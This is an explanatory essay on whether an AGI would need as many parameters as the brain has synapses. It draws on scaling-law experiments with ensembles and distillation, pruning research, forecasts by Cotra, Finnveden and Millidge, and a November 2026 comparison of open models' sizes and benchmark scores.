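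Children also learn from more than words. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second. At that rate, one eye would deliver more than 50 bits for every synapse in the brain over 25 years of waking life. Most of those bits are predictable from the moment before, so the brain can learn much less from them than their number suggests. Hinton, who made the comparison between synapses and seconds in 2014, concluded that people must learn mainly from raw perception, because nothing else provides enough information each second. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak, so vision can't fully explain why people need so few words.

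### How far can extra parameters replace text?

Larger models learn more from each token, but the scaling law implies a limit. Under the corrected fit, a model 100 times the size of Chinchilla would reach Chinchilla's loss with about a fifth of the text. A model of unlimited size would still need about a seventh, because adding parameters doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

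That formula assumes the model sees each token once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens of web text if it could train on them any number of times. With ordinary training, a 300-million-parameter model improved over the first few passes, then got worse as it began to overfit, learning quirks of those texts that didn't help it predict new ones. Enlarging the model didn't solve the problem, since a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

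The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight that helped with only one sentence fades away, while one that helps repeatedly keeps getting pushed back up. Larger models need more of this pressure because they have more room to memorise accidents. The best setting for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned at each size, larger models always did better, and the loss followed

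L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, or seven per token, this formula leaves a gain of only about 0.035 from any further increase in size. A single network trained in this way therefore gets almost all the benefit of extra parameters long before it has 100,000 per token.

Kim and colleagues got further with ensembles, in which several models train separately on the same text and their predictions are averaged. Each model starts from different random weights and sees the text in a different order. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat the predicted limit for one model of any size. A 2023 theory by Allen-Zhu and Li may explain why. When any one of several features is enough to get most examples right, a single network tends to learn only some of those features, while separately trained networks learn different ones. The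 ensembles worked best when each model made more passes over the text, with less weight decay, and so overfitted more than would be best for a model used alone.

| Method, with 200 million tokens of text | Total parameters | Parameters per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, best size tested | up to 1.4 billion | up to 7 | 3.75 |
| One model, strong weight decay | 300 million | 1.5 | 3.57 |
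| One model, strong weight decay, extrapolated | unlimited | unlimited | 3.43 |
| One model, distilled from a model of the same size | 300 million | 1.5 | about 3.43 |
| Ensemble of eight | 2.4 billion | 12 | 3.32 |
| One model, distilled from the ensemble of eight | 300 million | 1.5 | 3.36 |
| Ensembles of unlimited number and size, extrapolated | unlimited | unlimited | 3.17 |

Ordinary training would need about five times as much text to reach the loss in the last row. To match the best ensemble the researchers actually trained, which combined five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, it would need 3.75 times as much.

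The distilled models are the most important evidence here. The researchers had the ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters. Distillation helped even when the teacher was no larger than the student, and that student matched the predicted limit for a single model of any size. So at least some of the benefit of spare parameters can come from extra computation instead.

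#### Later results and the size of the saving

Other groups have since confirmed that limited data requires different training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that strong weight decay reduced the coefficient that measures overfitting by about 70 percent. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that a model ten times larger needs about 2.5 times as much weight decay. It also worked out how best to divide a growing amount of computation between model size, passes over the data and ensemble members when training on 100 million tokens. Beyond a certain point, model size and the number of passes barely increased, and the added computation went into more ensemble members. Larger models overfit sooner, while adding members usually reduces overfitting.

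In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to build an ensemble with less compute. They trained two models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, on 100 million tokens and saved a copy of each after every two passes through the data. Each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before. The 128 copies together held 230 billion parameters, or 2,300 per token, although the best 16 did nearly as well as all 128. A longer run matched a simpler public recipe with about a thirteenth of the text, but an ordinary ensemble of eight models had already matched it with a tenth.

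Data savings of 5 to 13 times are small compared with a 100,000-fold difference in the amount of text. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since the experiments measured loss and people aren't trained to predict web pages. Still, if spare parameters were the main reason people learn from so little data, experiments with thousands of parameters per token should show a much larger effect. The brain may use its spare synapses in a way that these methods don't, but there is little direct evidence of that.

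Several other improvements save data without adding parameters. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes reports that models trained to fill in missing words in any order can beat ordinary language models when text is repeated. The newsletter *SlimQwen Compression, Elastic Models, and Aurora Optimization* covers a new rule for updating weights, from the developer Tilde, that keeps some units from falling idle early in training. Tilde says that on two tests of common sense, its 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, matched or came close to a larger Qwen3 model trained on 36 trillion. Those tests measure little of what the larger model learned.

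People may also inherit a better way of learning. *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that the human genome contains only about 700 megabytes of raw information, which must describe the whole body and can't favour any one language. The essay concludes that people inherit an ability to learn language rather than knowledge of language. An engineer who understood how that ability works could write it into a program's code, where it would take up no trained parameters.

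#### Reusing weights helps least when data is scarce

Huang and colleagues tested a form of weight reuse called latent feedback, in which a model feeds its final state for one token into its input for the next. Training this way requires running the same layers over the text more than once. The repetition made a model perform like one with about 1.14 times as many parameters, but used about 1.2 times the computation per token. The researchers then asked whether an ordinary model could make better use of the same computation by training on its text again.

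Whether latent feedback was a better use of computation than another pass over the data depended on how much distinct text the model had for its size. With computation equal to one ordinary pass, latent feedback did better only above about 75 distinct tokens per parameter. With enough computation for four passes, the threshold was about 12. Today's models have far more text than that for their size, and in the most favourable cases, latent feedback saved almost half the computation. But a learner with many more parameters than tokens would be far below the threshold, where another pass over the data helped more.

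The argument that weight reuse could allow a small AGI is thus strongest for a system that learns from an enormous amount of text, as language models do. A system that learned from as little data as a person does would be limited by data rather than parameters, so reusing weights would help it less.

### Does a smooth fit need more parameters?

The best-known mathematical argument for very large networks is Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). A function usually needs about n adjustable parameters to pass through n data points, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a smooth function needs about n × d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions of each input.

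Smooth here means that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output. The Lipschitz constant measures this as the steepest slope anywhere in the function. For a function with p parameters that fits the data closely, it must be at least about

√(nd/p)

leaving out constants and logarithms. For 10,000 data points in 100 dimensions, a function with 10,000 parameters must have a slope of at least about 10 somewhere. To bring that down to 1, it needs about a million parameters.

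The proof relies on the fact that a smooth function in high-dimensional space has nearly the same value at almost every random point. Such a function is therefore very unlikely to match a long list of random labels. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the chance is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so unless p is at least about nd/L², it is unlikely that any of them fits the labels.

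The result depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs are spread out so that every smooth function stays close to its average, as they are on a high-dimensional sphere. This property is called isoperimetry.
- The labels contain noise, and the function fits them more closely than the noise should allow, so it must have memorised some of the noise.
- The parameters aren't astronomically large, and small changes in them cause only limited changes in the function.

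*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions, extending the law to functions with several outputs and to data points that depend on one another, as successive moments of experience do. However, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but they guessed that digits vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, so the formula predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. Networks that resisted small, deliberately misleading changes to the images had 200,000 to 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison highly speculative.

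The formula can't reliably be applied to the brain. If each of 800 million seconds is a data point with 125,000 dimensions, n × d is 10^14, the usual synapse count, but nothing justifies that number of dimensions, and a different choice would give a different answer. People also forget most of what happens to them, so they don't fit every moment of their lives closely enough for the theorem to apply.

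More importantly, the number of parameters the theorem requires rises with the amount of data. A network must therefore be large to memorise a lot of noisy data smoothly, but the theorem gives no reason for a learner with little data to be larger than one with a lot.

### Spare capacity as room for weak hypotheses

Byrnes first heard the argument for spare synapses when he asked AI_WAIFU, a pseudonymous commentator, about the gap between how many synapses the brain has and how much it knows. AI_WAIFU thought that brains contain 100 to 1,000 times less information than language models but operate in a "grossly over-parameterized regime to get better data efficiency". The extra synapses would also compensate for the brain's small power supply and for neurons that misfire or die, but a computer chip has little need for that protection.

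At first Byrnes doubted that the brain could have a thousand times more capacity than it needed. By June 2024 he had found an explanation he considered plausible. In his account, a small part of the cortex's capacity holds the model of the world that a person believes and acts on. The brain uses the rest to track an enormous number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one builds up.

Suppose a new colleague is late on Monday. She might be unreliable, her train might have been delayed, or she might work different hours. One morning isn't enough to decide, but a mind that keeps a weak record of each possibility can combine Monday's evidence with Thursday's. A mind with room only for its current beliefs would have to discard Monday's evidence, so it would need more late mornings to reach the same conclusion. Once the matter is settled, the record of the rejected explanations is useless.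 Byrnes thinks this would explain why training a large model and compressing it often produces a better small model than training a small one directly.

Work by Mandal and colleagues gives the idea some support. They started from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that makes predictions by averaging over every explanation a computer program could express, with more weight on simpler ones. Their saved copies serve as the explanations. When they fitted the weight given to each copy on new text, some copies that predicted poorly alone received substantial weight because they complemented the others. However, each of these explanations was a whole network, whereas Byrnes describes many faint possibilities inside a single network.

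The hypotheses may not need separate storage. Before he accepted the account, Byrnes argued that if 99.9 percent of a network can be removed, there is probably a way to make the same updates to the compressed version. Mathematicians can already calculate, without storing any weights, what certain infinitely wide networks would learn. But the method has to compare every training example with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of examples.

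Training can also test possible connections in turn. In 2020, Evci and colleagues trained image networks that had only a fraction of the usual connections at any time. Every so often, the algorithm removed the weakest connections and added new ones where they would reduce the error fastest. A network with a fifth of the connections matched the full one after about five times as many training steps on the same images, so extra computation again took the place of spare parameters.

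### Learning with a large network, running a small one

Researchers can often prune, or remove, many of a trained network's weights without reducing its ability much. In 2015, Han and colleagues pruned the smallest weights from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and retrained the rest. The network kept its accuracy with 6.7 million weights instead of 61 million.

In 2018, Frankle and Carbin tested whether a small network could be trained in place of a large one. They pruned a trained network, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained them again. These small networks, often with 10 to 20 percent of the weights, learned as well as the full one. With new random values, they learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network succeeds because it contains many possible small networks, a few of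 which happen to start with good values. But their method only finds such a small network after training the full one, and for larger networks it worked only if the weights were reset to values from slightly later in training. The hypothesis fits Byrnes's account well, since it implies that most of the network is needed only for the search.

Large language models have proved harder to prune than early image networks. In 2023, Frantar and Alistarh removed about half the weights of OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, with little increase in loss. OPT had trained on only about one token per parameter, so it probably had a lot of unused capacity. Recent models train on far more tokens per parameter. In 2025, Nvidia cut a Nemotron model by only about a quarter, from 12 billion parameters to 9 billion, and also used distillation to recover lost performance.

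Low-precision weights save more memory but don't reduce the number of parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, has a trillion parameters, most of them stored in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, from the same year, restricts almost every weight to −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.6 bits, so its 2 billion parameters fit into 0.4 gigabytes. Microsoft reported an average benchmark score of 54.2, compared with 55.2 for a Qwen2.5 model that took up 2.6 gigabytes. Both models had low precision built into their training. Rounding the weights afterwards is riskier, and Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that it does more damage the more text a model has trained on. This may be because the extra text fills capacity that would otherwise be spare.

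Distillation can reduce the number of parameters further, by a factor of eight in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. It preserves reasoning skill better than knowledge, as the small DeepSeek models showed. Pruning also does uneven damage. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues found that the overall accuracy of pruned networks hardly changed, but their errors became concentrated in rare and unusual examples.

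Compression therefore supports the idea that learning can take more parameters than using what was learned. But today's models may have few parameters left to remove, because developers already train them on so much text for their size.

### Why childhood pruning is a poor comparison

Children's brains also lose a large share of their synapses. Huttenlocher reported in 1979 that synapses were about 50 percent denser in the frontal cortex of one- and two-year-olds than in that of adults. In 2011, Petanjek and colleagues reported two to three times as many dendritic spines in the prefrontal cortex in childhood as in adulthood, with the decline continuing to about age 30. The brain seems to start with a large network and then prune it, as AI developers sometimes do.

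The resemblance does little to support the case for a small AGI. The estimate of 100 to 300 trillion synapses comes from adult brains, so it already includes the reduction. Synapses use a lot of energy, and if the brain could discard 99 percent of them after learning, childhood would be an obvious time to do it. Instead it keeps a third or more, which suggests that the remaining ones are useful, although evolution may never have found a way to do without them.

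The timing is also different. Developers usually prune a network after training, but children lose synapses while they are learning to read and do arithmetic. Adults keep learning and can still form new synapses. In 2009, Xu and colleagues saw new spines appear in mice within an hour of the mice starting to learn to reach for food. A brain that adds and removes connections throughout life is closer to the networks that Evci and colleagues trained than to a network pruned once after training.

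### What an AGI would need to keep learning

Most language models' weights stay fixed after deployment. The models can still use new information from a conversation or a file of notes, but an AGI would also have to master unfamiliar work, and Byrnes calls continued weight changes critical for that. If learning needs spare parameters, a developer couldn't remove them all before deploying the AGI.

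An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests how much data spare parameters might save. They further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training a single model on several passes through the text raised its average score on three mathematics tests from 24 to 36 percent. An ensemble of eight models reached 41 percent, slightly more than one model given ordinary training on 73 billion tokens. An ensemble of four did almost as well. So for learning a new subject, using four to eight times as many parameters saved a great deal of data, although some of the saving came from better training settings.

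Ordinary networks can also become steadily worse at learning new tasks when trained on one after another, as Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024. The problem went away when the researchers kept resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values. A system that learns for years may therefore need a reserve of fresh units, but the reserve can be small if the system constantly renews it.

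Every copy of an AGI might not need its own spare capacity. Copies could send their experience to one large model, which would learn from it and distil the results into an updated small model. The small copies would need little compute to run, but they would learn only when updates arrived, and the large model would still be part of the system. Byrnes guesses that weak hypotheses matter for less than one percent of the signals in the brain. He suggests that an AGI could therefore do most of its thinking with a compact model of what it believes, and turn to a larger store of weak hypotheses when something surprised it. That would make it faster, but its parameter count would have to include the store.

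The new knowledge itself would take up only a small share of a large model's parameters. At 100 bits per second, a rate that Byrnes considers high for a person, ten years of full-time work would add about 7 billion bits. Storing them at 2 bits per parameter would take fewer than 4 billion parameters. Even eight times as many would be only 3 percent of a trillion-parameter model.

A more demanding possibility is that the whole network must stay larger than its knowledge requires. Byrnes's upper estimate of what a person knows would fill 400 billion parameters at 2 bits each. If good learning took eight times that many, the AGI would need 3.2 trillion parameters. This is more than most of today's open models have, but well below the 10 to 30 trillion that would count as far fewer than the brain's synapses. The answer would change only if an AGI needed at least 25 times as many parameters as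 its knowledge fills, and no experiment so far has shown that a network gains much from a surplus that large.

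## How have forecasters turned the brain's size into a parameter count for AGI?

A scaling law predicts how far a language model's loss falls as the model grows, but not the size at which a model becomes as capable as a person. According to the corrected fit to the Chinchilla experiments, a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would reach a loss of about 1.88. A hundred-trillion-parameter model trained at the same ratio would reach about 1.83, and no model could get below 1.82. We can't tell from the formula whether the difference of 0.05 between the two models would separate a chatbot from an AGI or hardly matter.

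Measuring how well people predict text doesn't help to estimate AGI's size either. In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token in passages of web text, and the people did worse than even small language models. Forecasters therefore estimated AGI's size from the brain's.

### From operations to parameters

The most influential estimate came from Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when developers could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her main method took three steps from the brain to a parameter count:

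1. Carlsmith had estimated that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.
2. Cotra multiplied this by ten, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain. The result was 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.
3. She divided by about 30 to convert operations into parameters, which gave 3 × 10^14, or 300 trillion.

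The last step matters most for the parameter count. Typical networks performed 1 to 100 operations per parameter in each pass. Cotra expected a human-speed model to need between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes per second, judging by how often synapses fire and how quickly people speak, read and react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, and so 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She chose a ratio somewhat above the middle of the range because smaller models need less data, which gives developers a reason to use fewer parameters.

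Cotra's estimate of 300 trillion parameters is close to the brain's synapse count, but the agreement isn't independent evidence. Carlsmith's main method derived the brain's operations from its synapse count, and Cotra converted them back into connections by division. For a brain with 10^14 synapses, this amounts to assuming about three parameters per synapse.

The ratio in the third step would also reflect any saving from weight reuse. Cotra considered an extreme case, the "genome anchor", in which a model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. To perform 10^16 operations per second, it would have to use each parameter millions of times a second. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might search in a similar way.

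Cotra doubted that they could do so soon. Such a design would be closer to ordinary programming than to machine learning, and would probably require much more knowledge of how the brain works. She reasoned that if savings on that scale were easy, developers would already be using them to cut training costs. The later looping experiments support her view, because repeating layers helped less or started to hurt within a few dozen loops.

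Cotra's estimate was also far less precise than its median alone would suggest. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) gives her 80 percent interval as 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 parameters, which includes a trillion. If her distribution was roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she gave about a 30 percent chance to a model at or below the 10 to 30 trillion parameters that count as "far fewer". When she shared the draft, Cotra described its quantitative estimates as "very much in flux".

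Cotra's forecast of when TAI would arrive, with a median date of about 2050, has held up poorly. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which tripled every year, while she had assumed an annual gain of about 30 percent.

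That error doesn't show whether her parameter count is right, since nobody is known to have trained a model with 300 trillion parameters. But when a forum user put Chinchilla's data requirements into a copy of Cotra's calculation, the median training compute rose about 300-fold.

### Extrapolating benchmark scores

Lukas Finnveden reached a similar number by a different method. OpenAI had published scores for eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on dozens of language benchmarks. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that zero meant guessing and one meant the best achievable result, then averaged them across 11 types of task.

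Finnveden plotted the scores against loss rather than model size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, so a plot against size would have understated the benefit of making models larger. He extended the trend with straight lines and S-shaped curves, then used OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws to convert each loss into a model size. The extrapolated scores approached the maximum near Cotra's median of 300 trillion parameters, which he took as some evidence that her median was roughly right.

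He needed one of Cotra's assumptions to get from benchmark scores to AGI. She distinguished tasks by their "horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Predicting a token has a very short horizon, while learning a new trade might have a horizon of days or years. She assumed that human-level performance takes about the same number of parameters at every horizon, and that longer horizons only increase the training compute. If so, a model big enough to master short language tasks is also about big enough for all other tasks.

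Both parts of the argument look weaker now. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the larger GPT-3, so a given loss required a smaller model than the 2020 scaling laws implied. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, one of Finnveden's benchmarks, where people score about 95.6 percent. On WinoGrande it scored 87.5 percent, compared with 94 percent for people. If GPT-4 had the rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters, it came close to human scores at less than a hundredth of the extrapolated size.

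But GPT-4 wasn't an AGI, so near-human scores on these tests weren't enough to show that a model was one. Finnveden had written that a model could master the benchmarks and still be much worse than people at many important tasks. He had also thought his method slightly more likely to overestimate the required size than to underestimate it, because it considered only one way of building a model.

Benchmark scores are somewhat predictable. Finnveden updated his graph in 2022, in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, with results from Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Epoch AI later tested similar forecasts against known results and found that averages over many tasks were fairly predictable, though single tasks were less so. But forecasters still lack a benchmark score that reliably indicates general intelligence.

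### Matching models to regions of the brain

Beren Millidge's 2022 blog post *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* compares individual brain regions with models that do similar work. He multiplied the cortex's 16 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each to get 16 trillion parameters. For language, he considered only Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which he put at about 6 percent of the cortex, and estimated that they have the equivalent of 400 to 700 billion parameters. PaLM's parameter count was in the same range, and he judged the language models of the time to be roughly at human level, better than people at some language tasks and worse at others. He concluded that a parameter and a synapse are roughly equivalent, to within a factor of ten or so.

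The comparison worked less well for sight and hearing. By the same reasoning, human vision would need 3 to 5 trillion parameters and hearing about a trillion. Yet OpenAI's Whisper, with little more than a billion parameters, transcribed speech almost as well as people. Millidge suggested that weight sharing might make artificial networks more efficient at these tasks, or that the brain might do much more with sights and sounds than the models did. Including the brain's other regions, he estimated a total of 10 to 30 trillion parameters.

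This total depends on the figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron, which is at the bottom of the range Millidge cited. The human surgical sample had about 9,500 per neuron. At that density, 6 percent of the cortex would have around 9 trillion synapses, 17 times as many as PaLM had parameters. If PaLM matched people at language, his comparison would suggest that a parameter does the work of many synapses. That assumption is doubtful, because PaLM often failed at logic and consistency over long passages, and people may rely on other brain regions for those.

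### What would a brain-sized model cost to train?

Millidge guessed that training a model equivalent to the brain would cost $100 million to $1 billion, on the assumption that cost rises in proportion to parameters. But if the amount of text grows along with the model, the cost rises with the square of the size. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 10^14 parameters would need

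20 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^15 tokens

and

6 × 10^14 × 2 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Outside estimates put its training at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, making it one of the largest runs with a public estimate. Training the brain-sized model would take 2,400 times as much computation. According to Alexander's article, the computation used in the largest runs grows 3.6-fold a year. If that growth continued, developers would reach the level needed for the brain-sized model around 2031.

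The supply of text may be a harder limit. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the public internet contains about 300 trillion tokens of usable human writing. Even four passes through all of it would provide only 1.2 × 10^15 tokens, so developers would need synthetic text, video or some other source of data.

A mixture of experts would take less compute to train. A forum commenter estimated how much training data one would need if it had 250 trillion parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses, and used 8 trillion of them on each token. He started from the 40 tokens per parameter that suited Meta's dense Llama 3. He multiplied that by 6 because sparse models need more data per active parameter, and by another 1.5 because the best ratio seems to rise with scale. The result is roughly 350 tokens per active parameter, or 2.7 × 10^15 tokens.

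He put the training cost at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, though the usual formula gives 1.3 × 10^29. Either way, the model would have 2.5 times as many parameters as the dense one and need between a ninth and a sixth of the computation. It would still need hundreds of times more computation than Grok 4, and the commenter thought training it would take a $300 billion computing system built with 2029 hardware. An AGI trained before then would probably have fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, because nobody could afford to train a larger one.

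### Does the brain's size tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, rejected this approach in a 2021 essay. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because computers use energy very differently from brains. He argued that an AGI would use computation very differently too, so the brain's operations, and any parameter count derived from them, can't be used to work out what an artificial design requires. He also expected researchers to find a new approach long before they could train a brain-sized model.

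According to Alexander, no such new approach had appeared by 2026, and progress had continued along measurable trends. But he credits Yudkowsky with correctly expecting AGI sooner than Cotra did. The objection about design doesn't depend on either prediction.

Carlsmith had already accepted part of Yudkowsky's argument. He compared the brain to the only known bridge across a river. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a bridge might stand with far fewer. Similarly, the brain shows that 100 to 300 trillion synapses are enough for general intelligence when evolution has designed the rest of the system. Other designs might need fewer, and a poor one might need more. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong against treating the synapse count as a requirement. It is weaker against Cotra, who used the count as the centre of a very wide range, and Yudkowsky offers no better number.

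Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card could run an AGI, because his first estimate of what the brain stores, 10 gigabytes, would fit in the card's memory. His later limit of 100 gigabytes would be too large. The table converts his figures into 8-bit parameters and compares them with Cotra's.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations per parameter per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
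| Cotra, median | 10^16 | 30 | 300 trillion |
| Cotra, genome anchor | 10^16 | 13 million | 750 million |
| Byrnes, 100 gigabytes | 10^14 | 1,000 | 100 billion |
| Byrnes, 10 gigabytes | 10^14 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

Cotra's median parameter count is 30,000 times Byrnes's lowest. Their estimates of the computation differ by a factor of only 100, and the remaining factor of 300 comes from how often the system uses each parameter. An ordinary transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so it would reach Byrnes's ratio of 10,000 operations per parameter per second by processing 5,000 tokens for every second that a person thinks. The main dispute is whether such a small model could turn the extra processing into general intelligence. Experiments on looping and long reasoning have shown large gains only on some kinds of task.

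Other critics think today's models are still much too small. One forum commenter counted 50 bits per synapse, 16 for its strength and 34 for identifying the neuron it connects to. By that count, the cortex would have about 3,000 times the capacity of GPT-3. He noted that the memory of a top graphics processor had grown only from 32 to 80 gigabytes between 2017 and 2022, and calculated that at this rate closing the gap would take 44 years.

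The figure of 50 bits per synapse is too high, because the measured strengths hold at most about 5 bits and most of a synapse's address isn't learned. Developers also spread models over many processors, so one processor's memory doesn't limit a model's size. Even at 4.7 bits per synapse and 2 per parameter, the cortex has about 350 times the capacity of a trillion-parameter model. But people seem to use only a small fraction of that capacity, so the gap doesn't rule out a small AGI.

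In another forum exchange, one commenter argued that abstract reasoning evolved too recently for evolution to have optimised the brain for it, so a smaller network could probably do it equally well. Another replied that a chimpanzee-sized brain with much the same design evidently isn't enough, and that engineers have had even less time to improve their designs. Size therefore matters when the design stays fixed. But a transformer has a different design and trains on far more text than any primate could read, so the comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence of how large a transformer must be.

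### What has replaced parameters?

The prominent forecasts of 2025 and 2026 rarely use parameter counts. OpenAI stopped publishing the sizes of its main models with GPT-4 in 2023, and other leading developers have been similarly secretive. Size has also become a poor guide to ability, because more training text or longer reasoning can partly make up for a smaller network.

One alternative to a parameter count is effective compute. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's framework to include the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. According to Alexander, John Crox put newer growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025 and got 2030. The calculation still needs a threshold based partly on the brain, but the threshold is an amount of training compute rather than a number of parameters.

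The other replacement is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Alexander, models were approaching day-long tasks in 2026, and the group AI Futures guessed that models would need to handle tasks of several weeks to a few months before they could seriously speed up their own improvement. That threshold doesn't require a model to have any particular number of parameters.

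Forecasts based on compute also don't determine a network's size, because a large network trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time can use the same number of operations. Cotra's own report included a compute threshold, the "lifetime anchor", that requires no parameter count. It assumes that training an AGI takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, with some allowance for less efficient designs. Cotra first put it at 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, then raised it to 10^28 because she thought the lower levels implausible. It is the only one of her anchors that training runs have come close to. She gave it a weight of 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's summary.

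## How capable are today's models for their size?

In 2020, forecasters had to guess what a trillion-parameter language model could do. Several such models now have open weights, so anyone can check their size and test them. The largest of these has one to three percent as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Models a hundred times smaller have nearly matched much larger ones on some sets of tests, but they store far fewer facts and do worse on harder tasks.

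### Sizes and scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, scores them on two scales. The Progress Index combines results from many tests and adjusts for each test's difficulty, so it can cover both strong and weak models. The Intelligence Index is the average score on nine difficult tests, with a maximum of 100. Most of these tests involve long tasks, such as repairing software or completing office work.

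The table lists selected open models in November 2026. The Progress Index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* and *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, and the Intelligence Index scores come from its *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*. Dashes mark scores missing from these comparisons.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Progress Index | Intelligence Index |
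|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 | 46 |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 774 billion | 50 billion | 327 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 323 | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 321 | 30 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | 180 billion | 6 billion | 320 | – |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 318 | – |
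| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | – | 26 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 33 billion | 306 | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 303 | 20 |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 30 billion | 30 billion | 267 | – |
| K2 Horizon 7B (Institute of Foundation Models) | 7 billion | 7 billion | 263 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 31 billion | 254 | – |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the largest and best model in the table. An earlier version, Kimi K3, was the first open model to approach three trillion parameters, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. The largest Chinese models before it had 1.6 trillion. The brain has roughly 36 to 107 times as many synapses as Kimi has parameters.

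Among the other large models, size hardly predicts the score. Alibaba's 180-billion-parameter model scores two points higher than its 2.4-trillion-parameter model, so design and training can outweigh a thirteenfold difference in size. A model can also improve without getting larger. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of extra training raised Mistral Large 4's scores in coding and cyber defence before Mistral released the weights in October.

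The small models are more surprising. Qwen3.8 27B has about a hundredth of Kimi's parameters but scores only 38 points lower on the Progress Index. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is slightly larger and came out only about four months earlier, scores another 49 points lower. Reasoning time matters about as much. Qwen3.8 27B scores 303 with reasoning and 262 without it, a difference of 41 points with the same weights. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that switching from no reasoning to the highest setting doubles the model's score on the Intelligence Index from 10 to 20 and increases the time per task from 13.3 to 28.8 minutes.

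In November 2026 the American developer Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, an open looped transformer that also scored 20 on the Intelligence Index. No open model that used as few parameters per token scored higher. Unlike the controlled experiments, this result doesn't separate the effect of looping from that of everything else that went into training the model.

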